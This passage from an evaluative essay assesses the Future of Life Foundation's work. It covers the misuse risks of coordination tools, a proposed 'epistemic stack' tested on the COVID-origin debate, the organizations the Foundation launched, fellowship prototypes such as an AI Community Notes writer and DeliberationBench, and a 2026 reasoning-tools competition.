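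The same tools would also work very well for cartels. Two companies that secretly agree to hold back production are in much the same position as the two developers, and cartels often collapse because their members cheat and nobody can check. Forethought warns that small cliques could use coordination tools to gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. A reader asked Douglas why uplift would not produce a few factions, each harmonious inside, wrong about something crucial, and hostile to the others. Tools for understanding the world could backfire in a similar way if they give one group a private advantage. Sourbut worries that a group could turn better foresight into money or influence, use these to improve its foresight further, and pull away from everybody else.

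Sourbut proposes two safeguards. Builders should distribute a tool in ways that leave less room for misuse, or supply a countermeasure with it, and they should prefer designs that help good uses more than bad ones. For example, the two developers could use a tool that publishes the terms of every agreement and keeps only the inspection data secret, which would be acceptable to them but not to a price-fixing cartel. The safeguards are much weaker against somebody who copies the tool and removes the publishing step. They work best when a tool depends on a trusted operator, who can refuse customers, and worst when anyone can run the entire tool on their own computers.

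### The epistemic stack and the origins of COVID-19

The Foundation's most detailed idea for better investigation is the "full epistemic stack", which would cover every layer from raw observations to a considered view. FLF chose the origin of COVID-19 as a test case for its 2026 competition. In early 2024, Saar Wilf, the founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, and Peter Miller argued the question for 15 hours in a judged debate with $100,000 at stake. Both expert judges ruled decisively for an animal origin over a laboratory leak. Yet six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

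A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another before the evidence, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how much more probable that evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Disagreements about individual pieces of evidence multiply too. If two analysts differ by a factor of 200 on each of ten pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, they end up 200¹⁰ apart, or about 10²³. Analysts can also go wrong by multiplying evidence that is not independent. Many early patients had links to a market in Wuhan, and investigators found traces of the virus there. If both findings partly reflect how hard people searched the market, an analyst who treats them as separate counts the search twice, and a reader who sees only the final number can't detect either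 problem.

*A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, an essay Goldhaber and Sourbut wrote in a personal capacity, divides the work into three layers. Ingestion gathers the evidence and records where it came from, such as who took a sample at the market and when. Structure shows which evidence each claim rests on and which arguments answer which others. The link between the two market findings would appear in this layer, along with any rebuttal. In assessment, a reader, or software working for the reader, decides what to believe. Goldhaber and Sourbut think that forcing explicit probabilities or rigid rules on people who reason differently helped keep earlier tools from spreading, so they leave questions of trust to this last layer.

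With such a map, somebody could find the few judgments that produce most of the 23 orders of magnitude and investigate them. The map might also make contests like the debate fairer, since Rootclaim thinks it lost partly because the format favored the person who had memorized more. The analysts might still disagree on the answer, but Goldhaber and Sourbut expect people to agree much more easily on the state of a debate, including the biggest holes in each position. They also expect the map to resist manipulation, because an attempt to discredit an argument only adds another entry. But they admit that bias can return whenever somebody summarizes the entries, and most people will only ever read a summary.

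The weakest part of the plan is demand. Goldhaber and Sourbut list many earlier projects of this kind that achieved very little, and they think getting people to use the result is plausibly the biggest challenge. Vaintrob has the same worry about reasoning tools in general, and would either improve the platforms people already use or build for particular decision-makers who want help. Goldhaber and Sourbut mostly take the first approach. They expect few people to open the map directly, and want it to feed services such as Wikipedia, chatbots and Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to misleading posts.

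Their best argument is that most people would not need to check anything themselves. If everyone knows that everyone's AI assistant can trace a claim to its source, making things up becomes riskier even when no human checks. This deterrent depends on the assistants consulting the map, and a few companies decide what the most popular assistants do. To improve public reasoning, the Foundation may therefore have to persuade the same companies that the Institute is trying to restrain.

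## What has the Foundation produced so far?

The Future of Life Foundation has one well-documented launch, the AI policy group CARMA. It has also taken over a project from the Institute, funded a summer of prototype building and awarded prizes for methods of investigation. It originally planned to start organizations, and it has started far fewer than it hoped.

### The organizations

Aguirre said the Foundation had "sort of fully launched" the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), with Richard Mallah in charge. CARMA does technical work on AI policy. For example, it has adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, to AI systems. An analyst traces the ways a system could cause harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each one is.

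The Institute's licensing proposal depends on a method of this kind. Aguirre compares the proposal to the rules for aircraft, cars and drugs, which require makers to show before release that a product meets a numerical safety standard. A regulator can't require this of an AI company until there is an agreed way to calculate the numbers.

Wise Ancestors tries to keep threatened non-human species alive and to preserve their genetic information, or as Aguirre put it, to "back up some of the genetic data to the hard drive". He admitted that this was a different angle on extinction from the Foundation's usual one, but thought it could be interesting and useful.

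Aguirre did not say what kinds of help CARMA or Wise Ancestors received from the Foundation. Mallah had worked at the Institute for years, and the Institute had originally funded Wise Ancestors, so neither organization is much of a test of the Foundation's plan to identify a gap and then search the world for someone to fill it.

The Windfall Trust looks more like a product of that plan, but the Future of Life Institute, not the Foundation, seems to deserve the credit. The Trust began as an idea for a fund in which everyone on Earth would own a share. AI companies would pay into it if their profits passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of world GDP for a single company. The Institute researched how to set it up, including its legal and financial structure and its investment principles.

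The Trust now has a broader purpose. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast episode from a Washington think tank, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and societies prepare for AI's economic effects. Brown, the Trust's founder and chief executive, had spent two decades working on government and technology. The Foundation shares staff and directors with the Institute, so it may have helped behind the scenes, but this is a guess.

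A generous count might also include FLARE, the advocacy nonprofit for which the Foundation sought an operations manager, and Sylience, a company that came out of the 2025 fellowship. Adding both to CARMA, along with Wise Ancestors and even the Windfall Trust, gives five organizations. The Foundation tentatively planned three to five launches a year, which would have produced 9 to 15 organizations from 2024 to 2026, and more if counted from an earlier year.

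Lack of money probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because the Foundation started with $25 million. The small staff probably explains some of it. Aguirre said in 2024 that there were "a bunch of things in the hopper", and some of these may have failed the Foundation's own checks, which would be a good reason not to launch them. The Foundation also shifted much of its effort to AI for human reasoning in 2025.

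The number of organizations matters because nobody can reliably pick the excellent ones in advance. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of making a large difference, the chance that at least one would do so is about 79% with 15 organizations (1 − 0.9¹⁵) and 19% with two.

### What the fellows built

According to public summaries, the 2025 fellowship had 30 fellows and more than 25 projects. At the advertised rates, stipends and computing for 30 people would have cost between $900,000 and $1.65 million. That is at most about $66,000 per project, excluding the office and the Foundation's staff.

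The Foundation mostly got prototypes for that price, as can be expected from a 12-week program. Finding users for a prototype is harder, building a lasting organization around it is harder still, and showing that anyone made a better decision because of it is hardest. Three of the projects reached large numbers of people.

One was an AI that writes Community Notes for misleading posts on X. The AI drafts a note, and human raters decide whether X shows it. X doesn't simply count their votes, because a large political camp could then approve whatever suited it. Instead, X fits a model to all the ratings, roughly as follows:

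rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from political agreement. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is high enough after the model removes that approval. Suppose 800 raters lean one way and 200 lean the other. A note that 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller group like has 74% approval overall, while a note that 70% of each group likes has 70%. The first note would win a simple vote, but X's model scores the second higher because the first note's lead comes from political agreement.

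The fellowship's AI reportedly wrote the first AI note to pass this test, and the note had 2.5 million views. Passing is fairly good evidence of quality, since people who usually disagree had to find the note helpful. The view count doesn't show how many readers changed their minds or whether the note reduced the spread of the misleading post.

Polis 2.0 applies a similar principle to public consultation. It is a new version of Polis, a site where people write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. The software groups participants by how they vote, then looks for statements that every group supports. One way is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 10% in another scores 0.09, while one with 70% in both scores 0.49.

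About 1,000 Americans cast some 90,000 votes on Polis 2.0, or around 90 each, so people are evidently willing to do the work. But the consultation improves a decision only if a government or some other body acts on the top-ranked statements, and the number of votes is not evidence of that.

DeliberationBench examines whether AI changes people's opinions for the better, a question that the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues left open. It takes its standard from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue and questions experts before giving its views. In an experiment with about 4,000 people, participants discussed policy proposals with AI models. Their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of citizens in earlier deliberative polls.

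This is mildly reassuring. A model could still move people in the right direction with false claims, which people seldom notice, and citizens who deliberate carefully can also be wrong. The experiment tested models in ordinary use, so it provides little evidence about a model whose maker wants to push a particular view. A benchmark like this would have the most effect if AI companies ran it on each new model and changed the models that did badly.

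Several projects continued after the fellowship, but a project can continue with hardly any users, and it isn't clear how many of the tools people still use in late 2026.

### What the competition rewarded

The Foundation gave entrants to its 2026 competition a little over six weeks. Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) announced it on June 4 in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, with a deadline of July 19. One reader who was thinking of taking time off work to experiment with language models replied that this was too soon. The schedule must have favored people who already had existing work they could adapt.

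Entrants had two other test cases besides the origin of COVID-19. One was whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. FLF considers this question essentially closed, so the challenge was to show what the reassuring answer depends on and where it is weakest. The other was whether eggs are good for you, a question so vague that much of the work is deciding what to ask, such as whether the answer differs from person to person.

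FLF was willing to add to its prize fund of about $200,000 if it received a lot of strong work, and it awarded more than that. It capped each prize at $50,000, so at least five entries must have won prizes.

One of the winners, Bruce Lewis, received $5,000, the smallest prize. In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026) describes HowTruthful, a website that existed before the competition. Each page shows a single statement, a five-point scale for rating how true it is, and arguments for and against. Each argument has its own page with further arguments, so a reader can keep following them until the matter seems settled.

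The software is easy to use once an argument is in it, but entering one is tedious. Somebody has to split an essay or a video into separate statements and record which statements support or oppose others. Each statement must also make sense on its own, so a reply to "The sky is blue" has to say "The sky looks blue" rather than "It looks blue".

Lewis had always refused to add AI to HowTruthful because Lewis thought people should judge for themselves what is true. The competition changed Lewis's mind by separating gathering and structuring evidence from assessing it. Lewis's entry was a set of instructions for a user's own AI agent to turn a document or a YouTube video into a HowTruthful argument, linking each statement from a video to the moment someone made it. The user can correct the result, and only people rate the statements.

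The judges wrote more about the website's design than about the AI instructions. They disagreed about the design, which some found charmingly minimal, and they wanted "a bit more meat on the backend" so that many people could use the site together. Lewis has since added one-click publishing of a whole tree of arguments for users who pay $10 a year. People who rate someone else's published arguments now also get a linked, editable copy of the tree.

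This improves a small product and addresses a criticism from the judges, but it is some way from the shared body of knowledge that FLF hopes for, in which each investigation builds on earlier ones. Letting many people copy and alter a tree may even make it harder to see where a debate stands, unless the site also combines their versions.

Roughly 200 people also joined the competition's online forum, and some stayed on and kept improving their entries. Lewis also gained encouragement and a better way to describe the product, but mentions no further funding. FLF had said that only winners of the top prize were likely to get an offer of more paid work.

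Better decisions may appear first at FLF itself, since it hopes to use the winning tools to set its own priorities. If it redirected a grant because one of the tools exposed a weak argument, it could publish the argument and the amount of money involved, which would be stronger evidence that the tools improve decisions than prizes are.

### What would have happened without it?

HowTruthful would exist without the Foundation, but its AI import feature probably wouldn't, because Lewis had rejected every earlier idea of adding AI. The Foundation's $5,000 paid for the feature and may also have encouraged Lewis to keep going, after sometimes wondering whether anyone else cared. That seems good value, provided people use the feature.

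The same reasoning applies to fellows who arrived with a project already under way. Suppose a fellow had been working on a tool in the evenings, for eight hours a week. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week come to 480 hours, which would have taken 60 weeks at the earlier pace. With the fellowship, the fellow finishes this work 48 weeks sooner, unless another funder would have paid them to work full-time that summer anyway.

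Being first can make a project's impact look larger than it was. X opened Community Notes to AI writers generally, so if the fellowship's AI had not written the first approved note, another would probably have done so soon. The project has a lasting effect to the extent that its notes are better than those of other AI writers or cover posts the others miss. Polis also had a long history before version 2.0. Of the three projects, DeliberationBench may be the one others were least likely to build, because AI companies have little commercial reason to pay for a test that might show their products misleading people.

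It is harder to say what would have happened to the organizations without the Foundation. The Institute had already funded Wise Ancestors and could have kept it, and it could have hosted CARMA's research as one of its own programs. Its work on the Windfall Trust suggests it can develop a new organization itself. So the Foundation may have mostly contributed independence. A separate CARMA can choose its own projects and raise money from donors who dislike the Institute's campaigns, though its origins may still put some of them off.

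The Foundation could get better evidence than any of these guesses by asking the applicants who only just missed a place in the fellowship what they did next. The fellowship made little difference if they went on to build and launch nearly as much as the fellows did, and a lot if most of them dropped their projects. The groups would be small and the comparison rough, but it would take little more than a few dozen emails.

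Since 2026, such people have also been able to apply to Surplus, Chen's incubator. The Foundation makes less difference when it supports founders whom Surplus would have supported anyway, but this effect is limited as long as Surplus has little money.

The two could also help each other. The Foundation pays people to test an idea for a few weeks, which gives an incubator a much better pool of candidates than it would find by searching from scratch. If a former fellow or prize winner starts an organization through Surplus, the Foundation will have contributed, even though the launch won't appear in its own count.
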